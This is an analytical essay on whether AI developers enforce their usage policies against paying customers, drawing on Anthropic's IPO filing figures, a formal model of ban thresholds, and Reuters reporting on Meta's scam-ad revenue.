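# Verifying that AI developers enforce their own usage policies when enforcement costs them revenue

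## What usage policies prohibit and how developers enforce them

A usage policy, sometimes called an acceptable use policy, is a developer's set of rules on what people may do with its AI models. It has legal force because the developer writes it into the contract that customers accept when they sign up, or into the license of a model that anyone can download. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes these policies from model cards, the technical descriptions that developers publish with their models. A model card may list uses the developer advises against, but it is not an enforceable contract.

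A usage policy also differs from the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests. Those act on a single answer, and a customer who is refused can rephrase the request and keep paying. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models, a blocked answer does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to design weapons, write malware, or track people's movements and communications without their consent, among other things. The ban on tracking includes predictive policing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20 and cover ChatGPT and the company's other products, prohibit real-money gambling. Customers also need OpenAI's approval before using its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence work.

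Many of these bans depend on who is asking and why. Anthropic lets people probe a computer network for weaknesses if the network's owner has agreed, so the same request can be legitimate from one customer and a violation from another. Anthropic may also write different restrictions into its contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI may exempt some partners from specific rules. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) left permissions in existing agreements in place. An outsider who finds a customer apparently breaking the public rules therefore cannot tell whether that customer has a private exception.

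Other rules concern the buyer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* list the usage policy and a separate policy on supported regions as conditions of access. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the regional rule to any firm more than half owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, wherever the firm operates. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports use of its models by other firms' software, and neither China nor Russia is on it. Both companies also restrict resale.

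A developer has to look at customers' requests and the model's answers to catch forbidden uses. These are little help in catching forbidden buyers, because a subsidiary of a barred company may only want something ordinary, such as invoice templates. To catch those buyers, the developer needs ownership records, payment details and locations. A prohibited customer is a paying customer who breaks either kind of rule, and violating revenue is the income the developer books from that customer before cutting off access.

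### From sign-up to return: one customer's path

Enforcement includes finding a violation, reviewing it, acting on the account, hearing an appeal and keeping the customer from coming back. As an example, an invented company called Lark Street Analytics sells software to police forces abroad. Its product collects activists' posts and travel records and sends them to a language model, which returns a dossier on each person. Lark Street reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one firm's software send requests to another's, and pays according to use. Anthropic's rules on surveillance prohibit all of this.

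The first obstacle for Lark Street would be the check at sign-up, but it may not face one. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity and business checks for "a few use cases". Where they apply, an organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside vendor, Persona, collects the documents. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may also ask about a firm's activities or intended use and screen the firm for risk. But a firm that fails OpenAI's check can keep the access it already has, so the check restricts particular models and features more than the account itself. Lark Street could in any case pass by truthfully calling itself a data analytics firm.

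Detection then depends on what Lark Street sends. Developers run traffic through classifiers, programs that sort text into forbidden and permitted categories. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older and undated account, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action or queue a case for staff. For API customers, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* links warnings to thresholds of violating behavior across the customer's entire account. It does not specify whether the threshold is a count or a share. The difference could determine whether Lark Street gets a warning, because five hundred dossiers hidden among a hundred thousand harmless requests might exceed a count threshold but would make up only about 0.5% of its requests.

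Suppose the account crosses the line and a reviewer examines it. The dossiers look like police surveillance, but Anthropic's policy allows journalism and legal research by law enforcement agencies, and the text of a prompt may not be enough to tell which this is. The reviewer can ask the customer, because Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. The ban threshold is the level of certainty a company requires before it closes an account. A company that sets it high will keep more of its honest customers, but also more of its prohibited ones.

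Closure is usually the last of several measures. Anthropic may warn a customer, throttle it (slow down or cap its requests), suspend it or terminate its access. OpenAI describes a similar ladder, on which some violators receive a warning and a period in which to correct the problem before the company closes the account for good. Lark Street can go on buying during the warning stage, and under throttling too, though less. Anthropic's commercial terms make suspension easier than termination. The company may suspend a customer once it reasonably believes that a violation is occurring, whereas ending the contract for a material breach takes 30 days' notice and fails if the customer cures the breach in that time. (Anthropic may also end a contract for no stated reason, again with 30 days' notice, and may end it at once if the law forbids the sale.)

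Lark Street can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one reversal for every ten appeals. The total for bans does not separate paying customers from free accounts, or surveillance firms from people who signed up in the wrong country. If Anthropic had closed Lark Street's account, that ban would be counted the same way as a ban on a spammer's free account.

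A banned firm may also return. Anthropic forbids anyone to get around a ban by opening a new account or using access provided by someone else, but it can enforce this rule only if it recognizes the customer when a sister firm signs up with a different registration number and payment card. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organization, which should slow returns where OpenAI requires an identity check. When Anthropic tightened its ownership rule in 2025, it acknowledged that companies from barred regions were still gaining access, including through subsidiaries. If a banned firm returns this way, the developer's statistics still count the ban, but the developer continues to receive the firm's money.

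### What the developer sees in each sales channel

All of this assumes that the developer can read the traffic. How much it can read depends on where the customer buys.

Anthropic can see more of how people use Claude in its own app than elsewhere. It retains the prompts from users on its consumer plans and Claude's responses, so a reviewer can examine a conversation alongside the account details.

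By default, a developer can also see how firms that buy API access directly use its models, but it can agree to keep less of their data. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs. Anthropic also offers some organizations zero data retention, meaning it does not store their prompts and outputs. A developer can still screen each request as it arrives, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious a week later has little to read. These arrangements are for organizations with compliance needs, so some of the most valuable accounts may well be among the hardest to examine afterwards.

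Customers can also rent a model from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to models from many developers through a service named Bedrock. AWS does not pass customers' prompts or outputs to those developers, according to its *Data retention*. But for a few days in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic hold their traffic for 30 days and have people review it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Some customers objected that they had chosen Bedrock because their data never left AWS. AWS now does the reviewing itself. It keeps traffic for up to 30 days for Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, with exceptions for some approved customers, and keeps nothing for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

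AWS is therefore responsible for much of the enforcement of Anthropic's policy on Bedrock, and it also earns money from the customer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may question customers and suspend them for breaking its own rules or a developer's. In 2024 Klyman doubted that cloud companies were equipped for this. AWS then offered models from seven developers, including Amazon, and Anthropic's list of prohibitions matched each of the other six on less than 60 percent of the categories in the study. There was little evidence at the time that cloud companies had built tools to enforce so many different policies. The human review of Fable traffic is a real change since then, but it covers only the newest Claude models.

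Lark Street might instead subscribe to a writing assistant that a third firm has built on Claude or on an OpenAI model. The developer may receive every prompt, but Lark Street's are mixed with those of the assistant's other users under one account. The developer's contract is with the assistant's maker, and if it closes that account, it cuts off every innocent user along with Lark Street and gives up the revenue from all of them. OpenAI required firms to register their applications until November 2022, when it replaced that requirement with automated and manual monitoring. Since November 2026 it has required approval for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models, but a product does not need approval merely because it runs on one.

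Developers have the least control over models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once Lark Street copies the weights to its own machines, the developer has no log to read and no account to close. Klyman adds that the license may be weak, because it rests on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Companies with cautious lawyers will probably obey it anyway. Where the download is free, the developer also loses no sales by objecting, so enforcement mostly stops conflicting with revenue, but the developer has also lost most of its means to enforce the policy.

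### Long lists of rules, few facts about enforcement

Klyman examined the public usage policies of 30 AI developers as of 2024 and found 127 distinct uses that at least one policy explicitly prohibited. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 restrictions, and OpenAI had 46. Twenty-six developers banned misinformation or disinformation and 26 banned harassment, but only seven named weapons and only seven named surveillance. Every policy also had a general ban on illegal content, so a use that a policy didn't list was not always permitted.

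The length of a policy's list of prohibited uses is poor evidence of how strict the developer is. Developers who released their model weights prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for those who kept their weights private. Part of the reason may be that a rule is easier to write when nobody can enforce it. Klyman made the same point about usage policies in general, arguing that a firm that spends nothing on enforcement can publish a policy for free and use it as public relations.

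Far less information was available about enforcement itself. Klyman drew on reports by 14 developers, compiled for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. Ten gave some high-level detail about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason when they acted. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. That could mean that nobody had broken the rules, which is hard to believe of a product that size, that Google handled violations under another policy, or that it was not looking for violations.

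Anthropic now publishes counts of bans and appeals, and both it and OpenAI explain how a customer can contest a decision. Developers' rules still vary a good deal. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025 and found specific bans on weapons development only at Anthropic and OpenAI. They also pointed to a case in which outsiders could see a rule failing. In the weeks after December 25, 2025, people used xAI's model Grok to make at least 20,000 sexualized images of women and children. xAI had announced that it would suspend users who did this, but Davidson and colleagues saw little sign that anything had stopped them.

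Those images became public, but a dossier that Lark Street sells to a police force does not become public, and neither does a subsidiary's invoice template. For most violations, a regulator or journalist can read the rule but can't watch the developer apply it. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer never noticed an account, noticed it and decided to keep it, or quietly granted it an exception. The developer knows which of these happened, but it has to judge the conduct of a customer who pays it.

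## Estimating how much a developer earns from prohibited customers

Outsiders seldom learn what a developer earns from customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public, that prohibited customers had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must file a description of its business, finances and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue over material errors in it.

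Anthropic's filing said that customers flagged for violations accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, but it gave no dollar amount and left third-quarter revenue blank. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (Van Ess, 2026) applied the percentage to first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, for a minimum of $814 million to $1.14 billion. A week later Anthropic amended the filing, and *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported nine-month revenue of $33.242 billion. Applying the same percentage to that figure gives about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

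That is a lot of money even for Anthropic, whose operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the violating share was the same in that quarter as over the nine months, prohibited customers paid Anthropic between $578 million and $809 million that quarter.

Anthropic would probably lose much less than $2 billion in profit by dropping prohibited customers who pay it $2 billion, because it would no longer have to run computers to answer their requests. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Cutting off a heavy user frees some of that capacity.

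### What Anthropic counted

The estimate covers customers who used Anthropic's products "in violation of our usage policy or commercial terms", so it includes both customers who used them harmfully and customers who weren't allowed to buy them. Lark Street, the hypothetical firm that sells dossiers on activists, would count in the same way as a barred company's subsidiary that only used the products to make invoice templates.

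*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think much of the money came from distillation, which means sending a model an enormous number of queries and using the answers to train another model. If those experts are right, many of the prohibited customers were copying Claude, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them even though they pay. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) recounts that Anthropic warned in the filing that copying could help competitors launch cheaper products. So the total could fall sharply because Anthropic had removed the customers copying Claude, while customers like Lark Street, who don't threaten its market share, remained. A breakdown of the total by type of violation would show whether this had happened.

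Anthropic did not identify any of the customers. The same $2 billion could come from 20,000 customers who each spent $100,000 before Anthropic acted, or from 100 who each spent $20 million. Thousands of smaller accounts would suggest that Anthropic had trouble keeping up with them. A hundred large accounts would be more worrying, because only about 250 customers brought in more than $10 million each over the year to September, few enough for staff to know each of them.

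A single decision about a very large customer could also change the estimate. Fried reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the nine months, an average of 5% each. This isn't evidence that any of the five broke Anthropic's terms, but if Anthropic judged that one customer of that size had, the share of revenue from violating customers would roughly double.

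The wording attaches the revenue to customers rather than to requests, so Lark Street's harmless requests may count along with its dossiers. This would make the estimate larger than the income from the forbidden requests alone. It is still a sensible way to measure the conflict of interest, because closing the account would cost Anthropic all of Lark Street's business.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, which may be before it detects a violation and cuts off access. A customer paying $1 million a month would add about $100,000 to the total revenue from prohibited customers if caught after three days, and $8 million if caught after eight months.

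It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted customers it had caught but not yet restricted, such as those it had warned. If it didn't, the estimate omits the accounts on which a developer would be tempted to delay enforcement.

### Correcting for violators the developer misses

The estimate describes customers whom Anthropic identified, and Anthropic said that it may change as monitoring improves and turns up activity the company had missed. To allow for the missing customers, one needs the detection rate, the share of all violators that the developer finds. If the developer finds a fraction *d* of violating revenue, then the share it observes is *d* times the true share, and so:

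true share = observed share ÷ *d*

If the observed share is 6% and the detection rate is 60%, the true share is 10%. The table applies the same division to Anthropic's range, using hypothetical detection rates.

| Detection rate | True share if 5% observed | If 6% observed | If 7% observed | Violating revenue over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% | $1.7–2.3 billion |
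| 80% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 8.8% | $2.1–2.9 billion |
| 60% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 11.7% | $2.8–3.9 billion |
| 40% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | $4.2–5.8 billion |

Developers usually count accounts, and the percentage of violating accounts they detect can be very different from the percentage of violating revenue. Imagine 100 violating accounts, of which ten pay $1 million each and ninety pay $10,000 each. A developer that finds 60 of them has a detection rate of 60%. It has found 96% of the violating revenue if those 60 include all ten large accounts, but only 24% if they include just two. If the accounts it found provide 6% of its total revenue, the true share from violating accounts is close to 6% in the first case and about 25% in the second. A developer that was lenient toward its biggest customers would look like the second case.

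Wrongly labeling customers as violators makes the observed share too high. If 5% of the revenue that a developer labels as violating comes from customers who broke no rule, the observed 6% should be corrected to 5.7%, and dividing that by the 60% detection rate gives a true share of 9.5%. Wrong labels would have to be very common to cancel out a low detection rate.

Anthropic's sales through cloud companies are one reason to suspect that its detection rate is well below 100%. Fried reports that nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS does not pass its customers' prompts to the developer. In the extreme case where Anthropic found violators only among customers who bought from it directly, 6% of all revenue would be about 12% of direct revenue. If cloud customers broke the rules just as often, the true share across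 the company would also be about 12%, and Anthropic would have found half of it. The real gap is probably smaller, because cloud companies do some enforcement of their own.

A better detection system raises the reported share of revenue from prohibited customers even when customers behave as before. A developer that reports 4% one year and 7% the next may have let in more violators, or it may have detected more of the ones it already had. Treating a lower share as a better result therefore gives developers a reason not to look for violators.

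### More enforcement, slower growth

Anthropic told investors that in August and September 2026 it had expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators, and that it expected violators' share of its revenue to shrink. It warned that this could reduce its revenue and growth and make its results harder to predict, and that some customers might get around the restrictions or come back through replacement accounts.

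How much a developer's growth suffers from cutting off prohibited customers depends on how fast the rest of its business is expanding. Suppose a developer has $100 of revenue in one quarter, $6 of it from prohibited customers, and cuts them all off in the next. If sales to everyone else rise 47% in that next quarter, total revenue rises by 38%. If they rise by only 10%, total revenue rises by about 3%. The loss happens once, but it is much harder to hide from shareholders when the company is no longer growing quickly.

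*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Anthropic attributed a reduction of about $600 million between the two quarters to lower prices on new models and contractual discounts. It did not estimate the effect of closing accounts, so these figures don't justify crediting the slowdown to enforcement.

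The nine-month average also doesn't show what effect the new systems had. The third quarter supplied 51% of the nine months' revenue, so if the overall share was 6% and enforcement had cut the third-quarter share to 4%, the first-half share must have been about 8%. But the new systems may also have caught customers who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so the share could have been higher in the third quarter than in the first half.

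A sympathetic reader can see this as candor. Anthropic quantified an embarrassing problem, which required it to look for violators and add up what they had paid. It was also expanding enforcement while preparing to sell shares, when a company would normally want its growth to look as strong as possible. Its revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and almost any review team would fall behind under those conditions.

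Anthropic's conduct can also be read less favorably, because it collected the money for most of the year before the expansion, even though it had published its rules long before. It may also have made the disclosure more for legal reasons than out of candor. A company that expects to lose part of its revenue has to warn investors or risk a lawsuit, and Anthropic disclosed other unwelcome facts in the same filing, including a demand for information from the US Federal Trade Commission.

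The percentage fits both accounts. It is good evidence that Anthropic measures revenue from policy violations and acts against some of the customers responsible, but it doesn't show how quickly. To judge speed, an outsider would need to know how long each customer kept buying after Anthropic first had grounds for suspicion, with the largest customers given the most weight. Anthropic could publish those intervals without naming anyone.

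Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and listed companies in the United States report their results every quarter. If Anthropic repeats the estimate in later filings using the same definition, investors can check whether the estimated share shrinks as the company predicted. They would still need to know whether detection had improved in the meantime.

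### Comparing Anthropic with other developers

Anthropic described the gap between providing a service and catching a violation as common across the industry. This is plausible, because any developer that charges for usage can be paid before it knows what the customer is doing. But this doesn't show that OpenAI, Google and xAI earn a similar share of their revenue from customers whose violations they have not yet caught.

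A fair comparison between developers would need figures that count the same things. One developer might count only revenue from harmful uses, while Anthropic also counts revenue from prohibited buyers. It would also be more useful to report this revenue as a percentage of AI model sales than of the whole company's sales. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so revenue from violations involving its AI models would look tiny as a percentage of total sales. The same problem arises with xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

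Even if developers used the same definitions, their figures would not be comparable without detection rates. A developer that reports 2% of its revenue as violating and finds a fifth of such revenue has the same true share, 10%, as one that reports 6% and finds three-fifths, but it would look three times cleaner. A developer that reported nothing might look cleaner still, so a missing figure should never count in a company's favor. In online advertising, estimates of Meta's income from scam advertisements reached the public through leaked internal documents, not through a filing like Anthropic's.

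### Customers that Anthropic turned away

Anthropic has also publicly given up revenue, which its defenders can reasonably cite as evidence that it means what it writes in its policies. For example, it adopted a rule against Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and in early 2026 it refused to drop its limits on the US Defense Department's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

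The 2025 rule cost Anthropic what the barred companies would have gone on paying, minus whatever they continued to pay through other accounts. Anthropic was much smaller when it announced the ban in the third quarter of 2025, with revenue of $1.382 billion that quarter. Five to seven percent of its revenue in the same quarter of 2026 would be $848 million to $1.19 billion, or about 61 to 86 percent of its total revenue a year earlier. Some barred companies may well be among the prohibited customers in the 2026 estimate. Zhou reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that third parties had circumvented its controls.

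The dispute with the Defense Department had consequences for Anthropic beyond the contract. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic warned of possible "material revenue losses", according to the Reuters report *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). Anthropic chose to hold to its limits, but the government decided how severe the penalty would be, so an estimate of what the company sacrificed for its rules should separate the two. Its decision in June to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer is another separate case, because it did so to comply with export restrictions.

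An expensive refusal is informative if a company that cared only about money would not have made it. Both of Anthropic's refusals meet that standard to some extent, and they count against the idea that its leaders will always make an exception for a big enough customer. But a public refusal can also win over employees, other customers and politicians, so a company that cared mainly about its reputation might refuse too.

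Routine enforcement offers no such reward. When a reviewer closes Lark Street's account, nobody outside Anthropic hears of it, and if the reviewer waits another month, Anthropic collects another month's payments. Customers like Lark Street are also harder to identify. Anthropic's leaders already knew they were dealing with the Defense Department, and Anthropic can identify many Chinese subsidiaries from ownership records. But someone has to find Lark Street among millions of accounts and then work out what its dossiers are for. A chief executive who would give up a government contract on principle may still employ too few reviewers to do that, or judge them by how little revenue their decisions lose.

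## Working out when enforcement pays

Reviewers at an AI developer are rarely certain when they suspect a customer like Lark Street. The developer loses an honest customer if it closes the account and the suspicion is wrong, and it may face a fine or a scandal if it leaves the account open and the suspicion is right. A company that cared only about profit would weigh these risks against the customer's value, and a short calculation gives the point at which it would close the account.

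### The ban threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a customer is violating the rules. Keeping the customer earns the company a profit of *V*. If the customer is in fact violating, keeping it also costs the company *F* in expected penalties. Banning the customer earns nothing, and if the customer was honest, the ban costs an extra *r*, such as the expense of an appeal or the business lost when other honest customers hear about it. On average, the two choices are worth:

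keeping = *V* − *pF*

banning = −(1 − *p*)*r*

Banning is the better choice when −(1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *V* − *pF*. Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives *p*(*F* + *r*) > *V* + *r*, and so the company bans when:

*p* > (*V* + *r*) ÷ (*F* + *r*)

The right-hand side is the ban threshold. Suppose a customer is worth $95 and a wrongful ban costs nothing extra. If the expected penalty is $100, the company bans only customers it is at least 95% sure are violating its policies. If the expected penalty is $1,000, the threshold falls to 9.5%. If the expected penalty is below $95, the threshold is above 100%, and the company keeps even customers it knows are violating them.

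| Expected penalty *F* | Ban threshold if *r* = 0 | Ban threshold if *r* = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | never bans | never bans |
| $100 | 95% | 97.5% |
| $200 | 47.5% | 65% |
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| $10,000 | 0.95% | 1.9% |

This way of thinking comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and punishment* (1968) treated law enforcement as a choice about how much to spend on catching offenders and how severely to punish them. Both choices affect *F*, which is the chance that the company is caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. A $1,000 penalty with a 10% chance of being imposed gives an *F* of $100. A government trying to lower the company's threshold from 95% to 9.5% could impose the $1,000 penalty every time, or keep the 10% chance and raise the penalty to $10,000.

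Making a company hand back what it earned from violators is therefore not enough. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, proposed this for scam advertising, and Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, endorsed it as a way to remove the incentive to ignore the problem. But if regulators find only half of the violating revenue, the company expects to hand back half of *V*, so *F* is less than *V* and banning violators still never pays. Unless regulators find all of the revenue, the penalty has to be larger than the amount they find.

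The company's threshold can be far from the one that is best for society. Replacing *F* with *H*, the harm that a violating customer does to other people, gives society's threshold. If a violator does $10,000 of harm and the company expects a penalty of only $100, society's threshold is 0.95% and the company's is 95%. The company keeps every customer whose probability of being a violator falls between the two. A fairer calculation also counts what honest customers lose when the company bans them by mistake. If that loss is $1,000, society's threshold rises to about 10%, so banning everyone who looks slightly suspicious would do more harm than good.

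The formula takes *p* as given, but a company also decides how hard to look for violations. Suppose it can pay to investigate a customer it would otherwise keep and learn for certain whether the customer is violating. The investigation only helps if the customer is violating, in which case the company avoids *F* and gives up *V*, so it is worth *p*(*F* − *V*). For a customer worth $95 with a 5% chance of violating, that is 25 cents if the expected penalty is $100 and about $45 if it is $1,000. A company facing weak penalties therefore has almost no reason to pay for reviewers, and the resulting low detection rate will look like a technical limitation.

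In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) modeled a social media platform that can remove its most extreme users. The platform loses those users but may gain moderate ones who disliked their posts. In their model, a platform funded by subscriptions always benefits from more accurate moderation technology, but one funded by advertising may not, because better technology can shrink its audience.

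Liu and colleagues also found that private companies are not always too lenient. In their model, both kinds of platform were more likely to moderate than a planner who cared about everyone's welfare, and the subscription platform was stricter when it did. But bad content in the model harms the platform's own users, who can leave. The activists in Lark Street's dossiers are not the developer's customers, so they have no subscription to cancel.

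### Meta's calculations

Few companies let outsiders see how they decide when enforcement pays. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reviewed internal documents that Meta had not intended to disclose, written over four years by its finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. The Pulitzer Prizes gave their reporting an award and have republished it.

Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. The projection estimates income from the offending ads, while Anthropic's 5% to 7% covers everything flagged customers paid, so the two are not directly comparable. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the projection "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected number. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that the company would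 say only that fraud was less than 10% of revenue, which corrects little because the 10.1% also covered ads for banned goods.

The documents also contain rough values for *V* and *F*. Every six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a celebrity or a brand. Its staff wrote in November 2024 that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement, and they expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

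If fines were the only cost of keeping scammers, a company with those numbers would never ban any. Meta did ban some, so it must have had other reasons. Stone said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on the platform. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus (2025) that ads work less well for every advertiser when people stop trusting them. *F* should include losses like these as well as fines.

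Financial incentives also affect which scams a company pursues. In 2022 Meta told its staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities and major brands, because these could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. It classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. A retired person who lost their savings to a fake investment fund suffered at least as much as a celebrity whose face was on the ad, but was less able to cost Meta money.

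Meta also spent little on detecting scams. In 2022, staff noted a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection. In 2023, they estimated that users were submitting about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Safety staff were also told to limit their use of Meta's computing power, which the company wanted for virtual reality and AI. Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

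### Meta's 95% threshold and what happened below it

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. If *r* were zero, that threshold would imply an expected penalty only about 5% greater than the advertiser's value. But a high threshold doesn't by itself prove greed, because a company that worried a great deal about honest advertisers could also choose 95%. For example, if an advertiser was worth $10 and banning an honest one cost an extra $900, an expected penalty of $58, nearly six times the advertiser's value, would lead to the same threshold.

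Meta's treatment of suspects below 95% is more informative, because it charged them more when it could have asked them to prove who they were, which honest businesses can usually do. Advertisers buy space on Meta's platforms in auctions, and under a policy introduced in 2024, a likely scammer had to pay more to win one, which Meta called a "penalty bid".

A higher price drives some scammers away, but it also makes those who stay more valuable, which raises *V* and therefore the threshold for banning them. Uren objected that penalty bids were as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to discourage scammers from buying them. Stone had already told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, Meta did not profit from the program overall, though it could still profit from particular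 advertisers.

One of these was Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Tengze, but didn't give a date. When Reuters visited the town listed in the company's official records, it found that the headquarters address did not exist, so checking the address would have made a probability estimate unnecessary.

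Meta's tolerance also rose with an advertiser's spending. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Mistaken flags could explain some of this difference. An advertiser that runs 100,000 ads will attract more of them than one that runs 20, so a fair rule would look at the rate of strikes instead of the count. Under the formula, profit could also explain it. If large scammers brought proportionally larger penalties, *V* and *F* would rise together and the threshold would stay the same. But when penalties don't grow with the size of the account, as with a single settlement that covers a company's whole conduct, leniency toward big spenders is profitable.

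### The revenue guardrail

A revenue guardrail can prevent a ban even when an account meets the threshold for one. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. If the team had found 200 advertisers it was certain were fraudulent, each paying $1 million over those six months, it could have closed only 135 of the accounts. Mistaken bans also counted toward the limit, so blocking honest advertisers reduced the number of scammers the team could block.

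If scams and banned goods made up 10.1% of revenue in that period, the guardrail allowed the team to remove about 1.5% of the violating revenue. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The effort's manager seems to have understood it differently, writing to colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

After a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, Meta executives also decided to cut the violating share of revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, then to 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut alone was almost 19 times as large as the guardrail. The target and the guardrail are still partly compatible, because when Meta removes a scammer from an auction, another advertiser usually buys the space, so the violating share can fall much more than total revenue does. Other teams and penalty bids may also have contributed.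 But under the plan, the decline would almost stop by 2027, when 5.8% of revenue would still come from ads that Meta's rules forbid.

### Halving the problem in China, then stopping

A company that tolerates violations can say it lacks the technology to find them, but Meta's experience in China makes that explanation hard to accept there.

Facebook and Instagram are blocked in China, but Chinese companies use them to advertise to people abroad, and in 2024 these companies paid Meta more than $18 billion. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team that cut the share to 9% during the second half of 2024. Ten percentage points of a year's revenue from these advertisers is about $1.8 billion.

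Then, according to an internal document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and a follow-up from Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded it and lifted a freeze on accepting new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the violating share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. He also said that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months. Even if all of this is true, Meta had found a method that worked, and it let the violating share almost double after it stopped using that method.

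In February 2025 managers stopped trying to make Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and aimed only to keep China's share of the harm from rising. Stone said Meta was focusing on the highest-risk harms to users worldwide. This could be a sensible use of limited staff, but it is harder to defend in China's case, because Meta believed China was the source of about a quarter of all its scam and banned-product ads.

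Meta also gave its 11 main Chinese resellers, agencies that buy ads for other firms, special protection from mistaken enforcement. When its systems flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which might take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to "accomplish their objectives". A company can therefore set a reasonable threshold and still collect most of the money by acting slowly once a customer crosses it.

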